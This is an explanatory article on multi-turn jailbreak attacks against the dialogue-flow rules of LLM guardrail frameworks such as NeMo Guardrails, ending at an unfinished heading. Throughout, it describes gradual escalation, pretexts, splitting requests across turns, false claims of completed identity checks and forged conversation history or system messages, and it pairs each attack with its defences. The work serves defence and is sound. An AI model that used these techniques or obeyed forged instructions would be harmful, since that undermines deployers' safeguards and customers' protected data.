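# Multi-turn jailbreak attacks on the dialogue rules of LLM guardrail frameworks, and the defences against them

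## What a conversation rule is and how one can be broken

Many companies now run chatbots that do one narrow job, such as answering questions about a bank card or handling the return of a faulty order. These chatbots use a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting how a given text continues. The model will generate text on almost any topic, so developers add rules. Some rules forbid harmful material. Others, called dialogue-flow constraints, govern which topics the conversation may cover or in what order its steps may come. Developers enforce these constraints with a guardrail, software around the model that checks or steers its input and output. Frameworks such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails provide a language for writing such rules.

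Security researchers call it a jailbreak when a user persuades a chatbot to break its rules. A multi-turn jailbreak uses several messages that build on one another. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. These attacks are hard for guardrails to detect because each message, read alone, may look like one from an ordinary customer.

### The parts of a chatbot application

The application's model retains nothing from one request to the next. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history every time. So when a customer types a fifth message, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the four earlier messages with their replies, and the new message into one long text, which the model continues. Both companies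 also offer to keep the history on their own servers so that the application doesn't have to resend it. The model still has to process the earlier turns, and OpenAI bills them as input again with each request.

Under this arrangement, whatever a user wrote at the start continues to influence every later reply. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text per request, called its context window. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), notes that long conversations may need to be truncated or summarised. An application that drops the oldest turns could drop the one in which the customer failed an identity check.

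Guardrails are separate from the model they protect. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's framework, describes the framework as a proxy between the user and the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks, sets out a general scheme in which the guardrail inspects the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user does, and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal. An attacker therefore has to beat both the guardrail and any resistance the model has of its own.

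### Rules about harm and rules about the path

The model's own resistance comes from safety training. The model's maker collects many responses, has people or another model rate them, and adjusts the model towards the ones that rated well. Rebedea and colleagues call the result an embedded rail and contrast it with programmable rails, which a developer writes and the framework applies while the application runs. Embedded rails are general, and a developer cannot easily change them after training. General safety training will not teach a model one bank's rule that a card must be frozen before anyone orders a replacement.

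Content filters are the most familiar kind of programmable guardrail. In NeMo Guardrails, these are moderation rails, which check a user's message or the bot's reply for forbidden content at any step of the conversation. Dialogue rails are the framework's form of dialogue-flow constraint. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the current documentation, assigns content safety to input and output checks, and flow control to dialogue rails, which apply policies across turns. Topic control appears there under both input checks and dialogue rails, since a developer can screen each message for its subject and can also write out the paths a conversation may take. A rule about the order of steps leaves the developer less choice between the two, because whether a step is allowed depends on what came before it.

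*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has a good example of an order rule. Its agent, Riley, handles card replacements for a fictional bank. Riley may look up an account to check the caller's answers, but must not read anything back, including the name on file, until the answers match. If they don't match or the caller refuses to answer, Riley goes no further and refers the caller to a published number. The test can then score separately whether Riley verified the caller before acting and whether it disclosed any private information.

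### Two kinds of violation

A content violation occurs when the bot produces harmful material, such as a string of insults when a caller asks Riley for a rhyme about a neighbour. Anyone who reads the reply can recognise the violation. A path violation occurs when the bot leaves its permitted topics or skips a required step, whether or not the result is harmful. For example, before asking who is calling, Riley might tell a caller that the new card will arrive in 14 business days. That sentence contains nothing objectionable, and it would have been the correct answer two turns later, after the identity check.

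Most published tests measure only content violations. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) say in *OffTopicEval* that most studies concentrate on generic harms. This is their impression rather than a count, but the usual definitions of a successful jailbreak are consistent with it. In Wang and colleagues' definition, a judge (a person or model) decides whether an attack succeeded based on the reply and a harmful objective. Such a judge cannot tell from those inputs alone whether the model skipped a required step in the conversation.

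Lei and colleagues built their own test for the neglected case. They gave each model a system prompt with a narrow purpose, 21 purposes in all, and asked questions outside it, mostly harmless factual ones from a standard examination set. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 refused 99% of the English questions when they were plainly worded, but 29% when the researchers reworded them to resemble requests within the bot's purpose. The models date from 2025 and each test was a single message, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems or long conversations. They do show that a model can recognise a boundary and still fail to enforce it when a question is reworded.

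Lei and colleagues argue that a bot which answers a forbidden but harmless question, such as a bank's chatbot answering a chemistry question, has lost control in a way that signals wider weakness. That inference seems too general. Training taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, whereas only a few lines of system prompt told it to avoid chemistry, so it may break the weaker chemistry rule and still refuse dangerous requests. There is a stronger reason to care about path violations when the skipped step protects something, as an identity check does.

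Nakash, Kour and colleagues measured that case directly in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). They took an existing benchmark of retail customer service, added a rule that the agent must authenticate the user before any sensitive action, and gave it a tool for doing so. This produced 30 test cases in which a previously legitimate request became a violation if the agent carried it out without authentication. Under attack, an agent running on GPT-4o broke the rule in 6.7% of trials and one running on Qwen2.5-70B in 46.7%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are best read as historical. The method is less dated because the researchers checked which actions the agent took and didn't have to judge whether a reply sounded harmful. *SOPBench* (2025) also separates content safety from what it calls operational compliance, which is whether an agent follows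 defined routines.

### What the attacker can do

For a customer-service bot, the attacker to plan for is an ordinary user at the chat window, who controls only the wording of their own messages. They are an adaptive attacker because they see each reply and adjust their next message to it. They cannot read the system prompt, alter the model or edit the history. A developer can edit the history, and Anthropic notes that earlier replies in it need not have come from the model. Anyone with that access can insert a made-up reply in which the bot agrees to a request, whereas a customer has to get the bot to agree during the conversation.

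*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests tool-using shop assistants under almost these conditions. The simulated user sees only the dialogue, not the assistant's policy, tool definitions or tool calls. Every attack aims at an action that the policy explicitly forbids.

Other studies assume a stronger attacker. Nakash and colleagues' attacking system reads the policy document and uses it to plan the attack. Some attacks use a model's internal signals, and others place the malicious instruction in a document that the bot retrieves, without the user's involvement. An ordinary user has none of these advantages, but assuming that the user knows nothing about the rules may make the defence look slightly stronger than it is. Shops publish their returns policies, and a patient customer can learn much about the other rules from the bot's refusals.

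### Why checking one message at a time can fail

A classifier that reads only the newest message cannot reliably enforce a rule that depends on earlier turns. For example, two customers send Riley the same message, "Yes, please go ahead," but only one has passed the identity check. The rule permits Riley to act in that customer's conversation and forbids it in the other. The classifier gives the same verdict in both because the messages are identical, so it must be wrong about one of them. Improving the classifier doesn't help, because the message doesn't show whether the customer has passed the identity check.

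Rules about topic are less clear-cut, but they can be broken in a similar way. A customer asks whether the card works in Lisbon, then whether restaurants there take it, then which ones near the river do, and finally, "Which of those would you choose for a Sunday lunch?" By then the bank's assistant is recommending restaurants. A strict topic check might have flagged the third message, but a lenient one could treat it as a question about card acceptance. No one can judge the last message without knowing what "those" refers to.

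In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitors by how much they can observe. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message or reply. A session-level monitor has the whole conversation. A cross-session monitor can link several conversations, which is necessary when an attacker spreads the work over separate chats. They conclude that turn-level mechanisms are structurally insufficient. The argument about f(m) supports this conclusion for path violations, but it needs qualifying for content violations. If a gradual build-up ends in one plainly harmful reply, an output check may still catch that reply, however innocent the messages were. The check fails when the replies are harmful only in combination.

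*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares single messages with conversations that pursue the same harmful aims. In the five categories of harm where single messages had succeeded least, using six turns raised the success rate by up to 44.8%. However, the single messages came from a separate attack generator, so some of the gap may reflect prompt quality rather than the number of turns.

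### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. The other common measures apply to defences that flag suspicious conversations. To illustrate them with a table of invented counts, suppose a guardrail has handled 1,000 conversations, 100 of them attacks.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
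| Legitimate conversations | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate conversations that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71, which is low if either of the two is low.

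The attack success rate cannot be calculated from the table alone, because it also depends on how many attacks the model itself refuses. If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, and the model refuses 8 of the 20 attacks that get through, 12 of the 100 attacks succeed, a rate of 12%. Wang and colleagues therefore report separately the share of attacks that pass the guardrail.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common attacks are. If the 100 attacks are mixed with 9,900 legitimate conversations, the same guardrail, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, raises 495 false alarms. Its precision falls to 14% and its F1 to 0.24. Attacks are probably even rarer among a bank's customers. A high F1 on a test set that is half attacks is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform in service.

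A check's false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per message or per conversation. If a check wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 18% of legitimate conversations that are 20 messages long.

Attack success rates are hard to compare between studies for similar reasons, one of which is the number of tries allowed. Nakash and colleagues ran each attack n = 4 times and counted the successes, c. They estimated the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. By this estimate, an attack that works in two runs out of four has a success rate of 50% with one try and 83% with two. A real user can usually start again, so the single-try figure tends to understate the risk.

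Studies also use different definitions of success. Nakash and colleagues require the assistant to carry out the specific forbidden action the attacker wanted. Hashemi Rad and colleagues compare the shop's database at the end of the conversation with its correct final state, and count a failure if the assistant used a forbidden tool or did not reach the correct outcome. In some of their tasks, after the attack fails, the simulated user asks for something the policy allows. An assistant that has become more cautious and refuses this request as well fails their test, but the attack would not count as a success under the stricter definition of Nakash and colleagues.

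## How NeMo Guardrails holds a conversation to a written path

NeMo Guardrails tracks a conversation's steps by translating each message into a short standard label, called its canonical form. It then uses ordinary program code to compare the labels with flows, which are sequences of user and bot steps that a developer wrote in advance. A language model normally does the translation, and it also chooses the next step when no flow applies.

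Rebedea and colleagues chose this division of labour because the simpler designs had drawbacks. In older customer-service bots, designers fixed the full list of things a user could mean and the full list of replies, which gave tight control, but the bots were rigid and took a lot of work to build and update. A language model on its own is flexible, but users can easily lead it off topic. The framework keeps the written sequences of the older bots and has a model fill in whatever the developer didn't write, which is where most of the framework's weak points come from.

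### The five kinds of rail

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* lists five kinds of rail. Input rails examine the user's message and can reject or alter it. Dialogue rails then determine what the bot should do next. If the bot needs passages from a document store, retrieval rails filter them. If it needs an action, meaning a code function such as an account lookup, execution rails check the action's input and output. The dialogue stage runs only if the developer has defined at least one user message, so an application can use the framework only as a content filter.

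The moderation rails that Rebedea and colleagues published in 2023 checked one message at a time. The input check used a model to judge whether the user's latest message would lead a language model to break its moderation policies. The output check used a model to judge whether the latest reply was legal, ethical and harmless. However, custom actions can read the full conversation record, so a developer could write a check that also covers earlier messages.

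### A bank's rules written as flows

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that gives a customer's balance only after an identity check and refuses to give investment advice. The developer writes these rules in Colang, the framework's own language, which mixes English phrases with Python-like syntax. Here is a version in Colang 1.0, without the fixed texts for two of the bot messages:

```
define user ask for balance
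  "How much is in my account?"
  "What's my current balance?"
  "Can you tell me what I have left?"

define user give security answers
  "I was born on 4 March 1980 and my postcode is AB1 2CD."

define user ask for investment advice
  "Which shares should I buy?"
  "Should I put my savings into a fund?"

define bot give balance
  "Your balance is $balance."

define bot refuse investment advice
  "I can't advise on investments."

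define flow balance
  user ask for balance
  if not $verified
    bot ask security questions
    user give security answers
    $verified = execute check_identity
  if $verified
    $balance = execute get_balance
    bot give balance
  else
    bot refer to phone line

define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot refuse investment advice
```

Each `define user` block pairs a canonical form with example sentences, and each `define bot` block holds the exact text of a reply. The flows connect these blocks. The word `execute` runs an action, here the bank's own code that checks the customer's answers against its records and looks up the account. The result goes into a variable such as `$verified`. Variables in Colang 1.0 are global, so any flow can read or change `$verified`. NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* uses authentication as its main example of a subflow, a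 block that several flows can call. A real bank would probably write it that way, so that balances, transfers and changes of address all share one check.

### From a message to a reply

A customer writes, "How much have I got until payday?" None of the bank's examples uses that wording. The runtime, the program that runs the flows, converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the five example sentences whose numbers are closest and puts them into a prompt with their labels. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* shows that the prompt also contains general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation up to the new message. The model continues this text with a label, ideally `ask for balance`. The runtime uses only the first line of the model's output.

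Next, the runtime looks for a flow with a step that follows that label. Flows have a default priority of 1. The built-in flow that prompts the model for a next step has a priority of 0.9, so a matching flow from the developer takes precedence. If none matches, the runtime finds the five most relevant flows and gives them to the model as examples for predicting the next step.

The next step is either an action or a bot message. For a bot message, the runtime uses the developer's fixed text, or picks at random if there are several versions. If there is no fixed text, the model writes the reply, with similar bot messages as examples. After each step, the runtime looks for the next one and stops when there are none left.

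| Decision | What code and written rules settle | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| What the message means | Which five example sentences go into the prompt | The label, which need not be one the developer defined |
| What happens next | The next step, if a flow matches the label | The next step, if no flow matches |
| Whether the customer passes the identity check | The result of `check_identity` | Only the label that leads to the check |
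| How the reply reads | The text, if the developer wrote one | The text of every other reply |

The number of model calls therefore depends on how much the developer wrote. In an example from NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a bot with a flow and fixed texts for greetings answers "Hello!" with one call in 0.48 seconds. It has no flow for "What is the capital of France?", so that question takes three calls and 1.79 seconds. Rebedea and colleagues say their three-step process takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as an ordinary model call. An optional setting has the model predict the label, the next step and the reply in a single call, but a matching flow still overrides the predicted step.

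### A conversation that stays on the path

The label `ask for balance` starts the bank's balance flow. `$verified` has no value yet, so the bot asks its security questions and waits. The customer replies with a date of birth and a postcode, which the model labels `give security answers`. `check_identity` finds that the answers match the bank's records. The flow then runs `get_balance` and inserts the result into the fixed sentence. When the customer then asks which shares to buy, the model labels the message `ask for investment advice` and the bot gives its fixed refusal. The runtime calls the model once for each of the three messages, only to get a label.

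A customer cannot get past the identity check in this flow by claiming to have already passed it, because only `check_identity` sets `$verified`. The balance is further protected because it appears in no prompt until `get_balance` runs, so the model cannot disclose it before then, although it could make up a figure. The ban on investment advice is weaker because the model learned about shares and funds in training and can discuss them without running an action. The bank therefore depends on the right flow starting every time.

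### A message that no flow covers

The customer's last message might instead be "My sister moved her savings into gold last year. What do people my age usually do?" The model might still label this `ask for investment advice`, and the bot would refuse. But it might generate `ask about saving habits`, a label the bank never defined. No flow would match, so the runtime would prompt the model for a next step. The model might produce `explain saving habits` and then a reply that recommends gold, which would break the bank's rule even though the runtime had worked as designed.

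Rebedea and colleagues intended the model to extend the developer's flows in this way. In their example, a travel bot has a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model produces a similar one when a user wants a flight. Suppose, though, that a customer of the bank asks for recent transactions and the developer forgot to write a flow for them. The balance flow is probably among the five that the model sees, but a flow is binding only when it matches the request. Here it serves only as an example, so the model may copy its identity check or leave it out.

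According to NVIDIA's architecture guide, the next step can be an action or a bot message, however the runtime chooses it. A careful developer would therefore also put the identity check inside the function that fetches the transactions, where the model's choice of step cannot affect it.

Developers can also override the built-in flow that consults the model. The bank could replace it with a fixed reply such as "I can't help with that here." This may be the better choice for a bank, even though the bot would refuse every legitimate question that nobody anticipated. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* (2025), a conference tutorial, calls this rigidity, which older bots also had, the "Prison of Structure".

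### A wrong label

Even when the right flow exists, it can fail to start because the model mislabels the message. If the bank also has a flow for questions about its savings accounts, the model might label a question about funds as a savings question, which would start the wrong flow. Mislabelling a savings question as one about funds annoys honest customers, who get a refusal when they ask about the interest rate on their own account.

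*Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) ties the framework's effectiveness closely to its search for similar examples. This is only partly right for the default configuration, where the search supplies five examples but the model can write a label that appears in none of them. For the question about the capital of France, the model wrote `ask general question`, although the developer had defined only greetings as user messages. The claim is more accurate when a developer turns on a setting that skips the model and uses the closest example's label. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* also lists settings for a minimum similarity and a fallback label, both empty by default. A developer could use these to send unfamiliar messages to a fixed refusal without calling the model.

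Skipping the model has a drawback in long conversations, because the search compares only the current message with the examples. A message such as "And the other one?" doesn't clearly match any of them. The model has the conversation so far in its prompt, so it can often work out what "the other one" is. But those earlier messages can also affect how it labels the current one. If a customer has spent five turns asking about the features of a savings account, the model may be more likely to label a sixth message, about funds, as another question about accounts.

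### How accurate the labels were in 2023

Rebedea and colleagues measured how often the labels and next steps were right. They converted two existing datasets of user messages into Colang applications, with a canonical form and a simple flow for each type of request. The banking dataset had 77 types of request and 231 test messages, and the small talk dataset had 76 types and 226 test messages. Both test sets had at most three messages of each type.

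They also varied how many example sentences per label the search could use. Some models expressed the right label in different words, so the researchers scored several models twice, once requiring an exact match and once accepting any label whose similarity score was at least 0.6. The banking results for four of the models were as follows.

| Model | Examples per label | Label, exact match | Label, similarity match | Next step, exact match | Next step, similarity match |
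|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | all | 77% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | – | 73% | – |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | – | 63% | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | all | 38% | 73% | 45% | 73% |
| falcon-7b-instruct | all | 70% | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| llama2-13b-chat | all | 76% | – | 78% | – |

On small talk, text-davinci-003 did better, with 89% of labels and 90% of next steps right.

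The next step was right more often than the label. With text-davinci-003 and all the examples, the gap on the banking set was about 14 messages out of 231. This is probably because the model sometimes wrote a label outside the defined list, so no flow matched, but it still guessed the right step. The fallback therefore helps with some ordinary requests, even though it puts the bank's ban on investment advice at risk.

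Rebedea and colleagues conclude that developers should supply at least three examples per label for good performance. In their banking figures, 35% of the labels were still wrong with three examples, so three seems too few for anything sensitive. One label in the bank's flows above has only one example.

All of these models are long obsolete, and current ones would very probably score higher. But the test used separate, ordinary messages, so even with current models it would not measure whether the framework keeps to an order of steps over a conversation or withstands a user trying to get round the rules. If the next step is right 83% of the time and errors are independent, three steps in a row are right only 57% of the time.

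The same paper does test hostile messages, but on the moderation rails, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On its own, text-davinci-003 declined 24% of the harmful requests. The figure rose to 87% with the input rail and 97% with both input and output rails. Using both also blocked 5% of the harmless requests. The stronger gpt-3.5-turbo went from 93% without rails to nearly 99% with both. The test covered only content violations in single messages.

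### Free text inside a permitted step

Even when the label and the flow are right, the model may still write the reply. In NVIDIA's tutorial *Topical Rails*, for example, a bot answers employees' questions about company policy and should not discuss cooking. With only general instructions, it refused a plain request for an apple pie recipe but began to cooperate when the user presented the recipe as part of the company's policy.

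The developer then added a flow that refuses questions about cooking. The reworded request received the label `ask about cooking`, which triggered the refusal. The flow had no fixed text for the refusal, so the model wrote it. The reply declined to give a recipe but confirmed the user's claim that the company lets employees cook in its kitchen. An input check and an output check both let the exchange through.

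This was a demonstration with one message, and the slip was harmless. The same could happen at the bank if the developer left out the fixed refusal. The model might instead generate, "I can't advise on investments, though funds have generally done better than savings accounts." The flow would record a refusal even though the customer had received advice. A fixed text prevents this and has no drawback for a balance or a refusal. It is less practical for steps such as explaining why a payment failed, where the right answer differs between customers. There the bank has to rely on output rails, which in the investment example would have to detect advice inside a refusal.

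### Losing track of the conversation

The identity rule depends on `$verified`, a variable that doesn't appear in the visible text of a chat. The framework's own record is a sequence of events that includes labels and actions as well as messages. If the bank's website stores only the text and passes it to a fresh copy of the framework after a restart, the new copy won't have the result of the identity check. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists limitations of the Colang 1.0 runtime, including that it has no explicit state object and slows down as events accumulate. The slowdown gives developers a reason to truncate long records.

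The harm this does depends on how the developer wrote the rule. The bank's flow tests `if not $verified`, so a missing value counts as a failure and the bot asks its questions again. But if a rule locks a customer out when `$failed_checks` reaches three, losing the count gives the customer three more guesses. It is safer to write rules so that missing information blocks the step.

GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), a copy of the project's change log, lists a breaking change in May 2026: version 0.22.0 rejects "Colang 2.0 public runtime state". This presumably stops outside callers from submitting their own saved state, which could include a record of an identity check that never took place.

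### What Colang 2.0 changes

NVIDIA rewrote both the language and its runtime for Colang 2.0. The most important difference for dialogue rules is how the runtime handles messages that no flow covers. In Colang 1.0, it calls the model by default. NVIDIA's *Dialog Rails* explains that in Colang 2.0 a flow, including the fallback, does nothing until the developer activates it or another flow calls it. The model therefore answers unexpected messages only if the developer activates the `llm continuation` flow.

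Without that flow, NVIDIA's simplest example bot responds only to "hi" and "hello". Adding it lets the bot also reply to "how are you?" with text the model generates. In another NVIDIA example, the only written flow is a greeting, but the bot also explains the difference between lemons and limes. A bank that copied this setup could have a bot that checks identity properly but also discusses subjects the bank wrote no flow for, such as fruit or shares.

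The fallback also has more freedom than in Colang 1.0. NVIDIA's *LLM Flows (llm.co)* describes the smaller flows that `llm continuation` switches on. When a user's intent has no handler, or an existing flow calls an undefined flow, the model generates a new flow and the runtime starts it. A developer who misspells a flow's name could therefore get an improvised version of that flow instead of a more useful error message.

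Developers can instead write a branch, `when unhandled user intent`, to control what happens after an unexpected message, as NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop* demonstrates. The bank could put its fixed refusal there. The model would still label the message, and a wrong label could still start the wrong flow, but the model would no longer choose the next step for messages outside the flows.

Colang 2.0 is still in beta, and version 1.0 remains the default. NVIDIA says its library of ready-made guardrails is not yet fully usable from 2.0. Many developers are therefore probably still using 1.0, where the fallback is active unless they override it.

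### Dialogue rails in 2026

NVIDIA's recent work on the framework has gone mainly into a second engine. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21.0 introduced this engine, IORails, in March 2026 to reduce delay by running input and output checks in parallel. IORails does not run dialogue rails, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*. It calls each check directly without interpreting a flow, and it keeps no conversation state.

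Dialogue rails still run on the older engine, LLMRails. NVIDIA now recommends that developers start the framework through a component that reads the configuration and picks the engine. If it finds dialogue rails, it falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason, or raises an error if the developer has required IORails. An upgrade should therefore not silently switch off the bank's flows.

Dialogue rails show little sign of new development, though. The key features in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 concern IORails, the reporting of individual checks, the server and connections to other services, and none extends dialogue rails. NVIDIA warned in the notes for an earlier version that dialogue rails did not support advanced reasoning models, which produce intermediate working before they answer. Both engines can now process this working, but the flows may still not run reliably with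 these models, so a developer should test the combination before relying on it.

The bank could move some of its rules to IORails, the faster engine. IORails supports a topic check on incoming messages, which could enforce the ban on investment advice, though it would have the same limits as any check that keeps no record of the conversation's steps. The identity flow would have to stay on LLMRails.

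## The kinds of multi-turn attack and what each exploits

Multi-turn attacks on a chatbot fall into roughly eight kinds. Some use the earlier turns in the prompt to influence the language model. Others exploit how the application stores the conversation or how much its refusals reveal. The kinds overlap, and an attacker can combine them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) sorts attacks into five categories by how risk builds up over a conversation. It presents these categories as a starting point because nobody has yet tested whether they are distinct.

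| Attack | What it exploits | Weak point in the bank's bot |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Earlier turns make the next small step seem normal | The conversation so far affects the label |
| A pretext built up over turns | The model cannot check what users say about themselves | The pretext can change a request's label |
| Building on the bot's own answer | The bot has already raised the subject | Replies without a fixed text |
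| One request divided over messages | Checks that judge each answer separately | No flow adds up what the bot has said |
| Digression | Messages that no flow covers | The fallback that lets the model choose the next step |
| A false claim that a step is done | The model may accept the claim as fact | Requests with no written identity check |
| Tampering with the stored history | A server that trusts the user's browser | Text or variables kept outside the server |
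| Automated retry | Informative refusals and unlimited attempts | Replies that reveal which answer was wrong |

### Escalation, pretexts and the bot's own words

In gradual escalation, each question follows naturally from the previous answer, and only the final one clearly asks for something the rules forbid. Suppose the bank's bot is not allowed to recommend investments, and a customer wants a recommendation. They ask how a savings account works, then how its interest compares with inflation, then why some people also hold shares, and finally how much of their savings a forty-year-old might move into shares. Crescendo, an attack method published in 2024, works this way. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes it as a series of innocuous requests that reaches the harmful content only after the conversation has built up enough shared context.

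Escalation works because the model continues the whole conversation and not just the latest message. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier turns, including the model's own replies, make the model more likely to go along with the next request. After several helpful answers about money, another helpful answer is probably a more natural continuation than a refusal. Training may also contribute. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers often train refusals on single-turn conversations, which could leave a model less reliable in the middle of a long one.

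Escalation works against the bank's bot only if the earlier questions cause the model to mislabel the last one, for example as a question about savings accounts. Otherwise the flow returns its fixed refusal.

A pretext can have the same effect without escalation. The customer might mention early on that they train new staff at the bank, return to the subject over several turns, and then ask for a sample recommendation for a training leaflet. The request is no milder than a direct one, but the model may label it as a question about training material. Mishra and colleagues describe a more persistent version, in which the user keeps reframing a refused request, for example as research, and builds on each partial answer. The bank should make no exception for staff, so that the right answer doesn't depend on who the customer claims to be, though the model may still mislabel the request.

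The customer can also build on what the bot has said. If the bot explains funds in its own words and mentions three types, the customer only has to ask for more about the third. That message doesn't mention investment, so a check that reads only that message can't detect the topic. Fixed texts reduce this risk because the bank decides in advance which subjects they mention.

### One request divided over several messages

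A newspaper's puzzle bot might have a rule against revealing the day's word. A player asks for the word's first letter, then how many vowels it has, then for a word that rhymes with it. Together the answers may give the word away, even though no single one does. The questions don't have to get bolder, as they do in escalation, and the player could ask them in almost any order.

Mishra and colleagues give a formal definition of failures that accumulate in this way. It uses two risk scores for each turn: g, which depends on that turn alone, and G, which also takes account of the earlier turns. A conversation qualifies if it meets three conditions:

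- The conversation as a whole breaks the policy.
- g stays below a threshold τ at every turn.
- G reaches a threshold θ at some turn.

The simplest choice for G would be a running total of g. Six answers that score 0.2 each would all pass a turn threshold of 0.5, but they add up to 1.2. Twenty ordinary messages that score 0.06 each also add up to 1.2, so a running total would flag some customers just for talking at length. A better score would have to measure whether the answers fit together, which is much harder.

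The definition requires only that some suitable G exists. It therefore excludes any attack that cannot be detected from the conversation history, and it does not establish whether a practical detector could find the others.

Dividing the request won't extract a balance from the bank's bot before the identity check, since the model doesn't have the figure yet. The tactic is more useful for getting investment advice. A customer could ask separately about the risks, costs and past returns of two funds and infer from the answers which one to choose. The bank would have to decide whether that breaks its rule, since the bot never made a recommendation.

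### Leaving the topic

A customer who has just checked their balance might ask the bank's bot to write a computer program. A digression like this needs no preparation if the model handles every message that no flow covers. The program is harmless, but the bank pays to generate it. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) note in *When AI Meets the Web* that criminals have already hijacked cloud-based language models and resold access to them.

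Kaya and colleagues studied 17 plugins, ready-made components that add a chatbot to a website. They estimate that about 97% of deployed chatbots have instructions to decline unrelated questions. To test such instructions, they tried ten times to get each of 11 commercial models to write a program while acting as a website's chatbot. Under the least restrictive system prompt, 11 of the 110 attempts succeeded, all on Google's Gemini models. No attempt succeeded under a system prompt that the researchers had hardened against misuse. The exchanges were short, so they are weak evidence of how well such instructions work when a customer drifts away from banking over twenty turns.

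### Claiming that a step is already done

A library's bot must ask for a card number before it renews a book, and a reader claims to have given the number to a member of staff that morning. If the bot accepts this, it renews the book without asking for the number. The same claim fails in the bank's balance flow because that flow relies on the bank's own code to check identity. It might work on a request for recent transactions if nobody wrote an identity check for those requests.

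For some steps, though, the customer's words are the only evidence. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a verifier, a second model that inspects every action that would change a customer's record. Some of its requirements call for a completed database lookup, while others concern the dialogue, such as whether the customer confirmed a booking after seeing a full summary. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the verifier's input in one experiment, the verifier blocked every change in 104 runs where the agent should have made one.

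A checker needs to read the dialogue to establish consent, because the required step is the customer saying yes. It should use the lookup to confirm identity, because a customer's claim to have passed the check doesn't prove that they did.

Kang and colleagues also found that agents with rules only in their system prompt were unreliable. They used 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse, so each task accounts for about four percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each handled 75% of the tasks correctly in all four trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 96%. With the verifier, all three reached 100%, and the verifier's refusals remained accurate in three further adversarial tests.

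Some attackers press the bot to skip a step without claiming to have done it. In one *VAmoS Bench* scenario, a caller who has lost a card pushes the bot to order a replacement before freezing the old one. If the bot gave in and froze the card afterwards, the final database could still look correct, so the test also checks the order of the bot's actions.

### Tampering with the stored history

Users normally cannot edit the conversation history, but some chat software keeps it in the user's browser and sends it back to the server with each new message. A user could alter that copy to make it look as though a hotel's bot had already agreed to help with homework.

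Eight of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined accepted such a history without checking that it was genuine. About 8,000 websites used these eight. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages, which a model normally treats as instructions from the developer. The researchers repeated their programming test with forged messages. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model wrote the program.

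| System prompt | Visitor's own message | Forged bot reply | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Hardened, with an explicit ban on programming | 0% | 15% | 24% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others don't accept additional system messages. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The attack works because models give more authority to text that doesn't appear to come from the user, and later models may also do this.

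In another test, the attacker tried to make the chatbot send a workplace notification containing a malicious link. Hardening the system prompt did not help, as attacks in visitors' own messages succeeded in 37% or 38% of runs under each of the three system prompts. Developers should therefore use a tool's own code to limit what the tool can do.

At the bank, a forged reply could affect the label of the next message or any free text that follows, but it could not set `$verified` as long as the variable stays on the server.

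The remedy is for the server to keep the history and accept only the new message from the browser. Kaya and colleagues recommend doing this or using the model provider's equivalent storage service. Alternatively, they suggest digitally signing each genuine message with a secret key that never leaves the server.

If each message is signed separately, an attacker could still delete a message, change the order or copy in a signed message from another conversation. Signing the whole sequence together with a conversation identifier would be safer. The guardrail should also check the entire history, because checking only the newest message would miss a forged earlier one. After Kaya and colleagues reported the fault, the makers of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most widely used plugin remained vulnerable, although it now logs a warning.

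### Retrying with feedback

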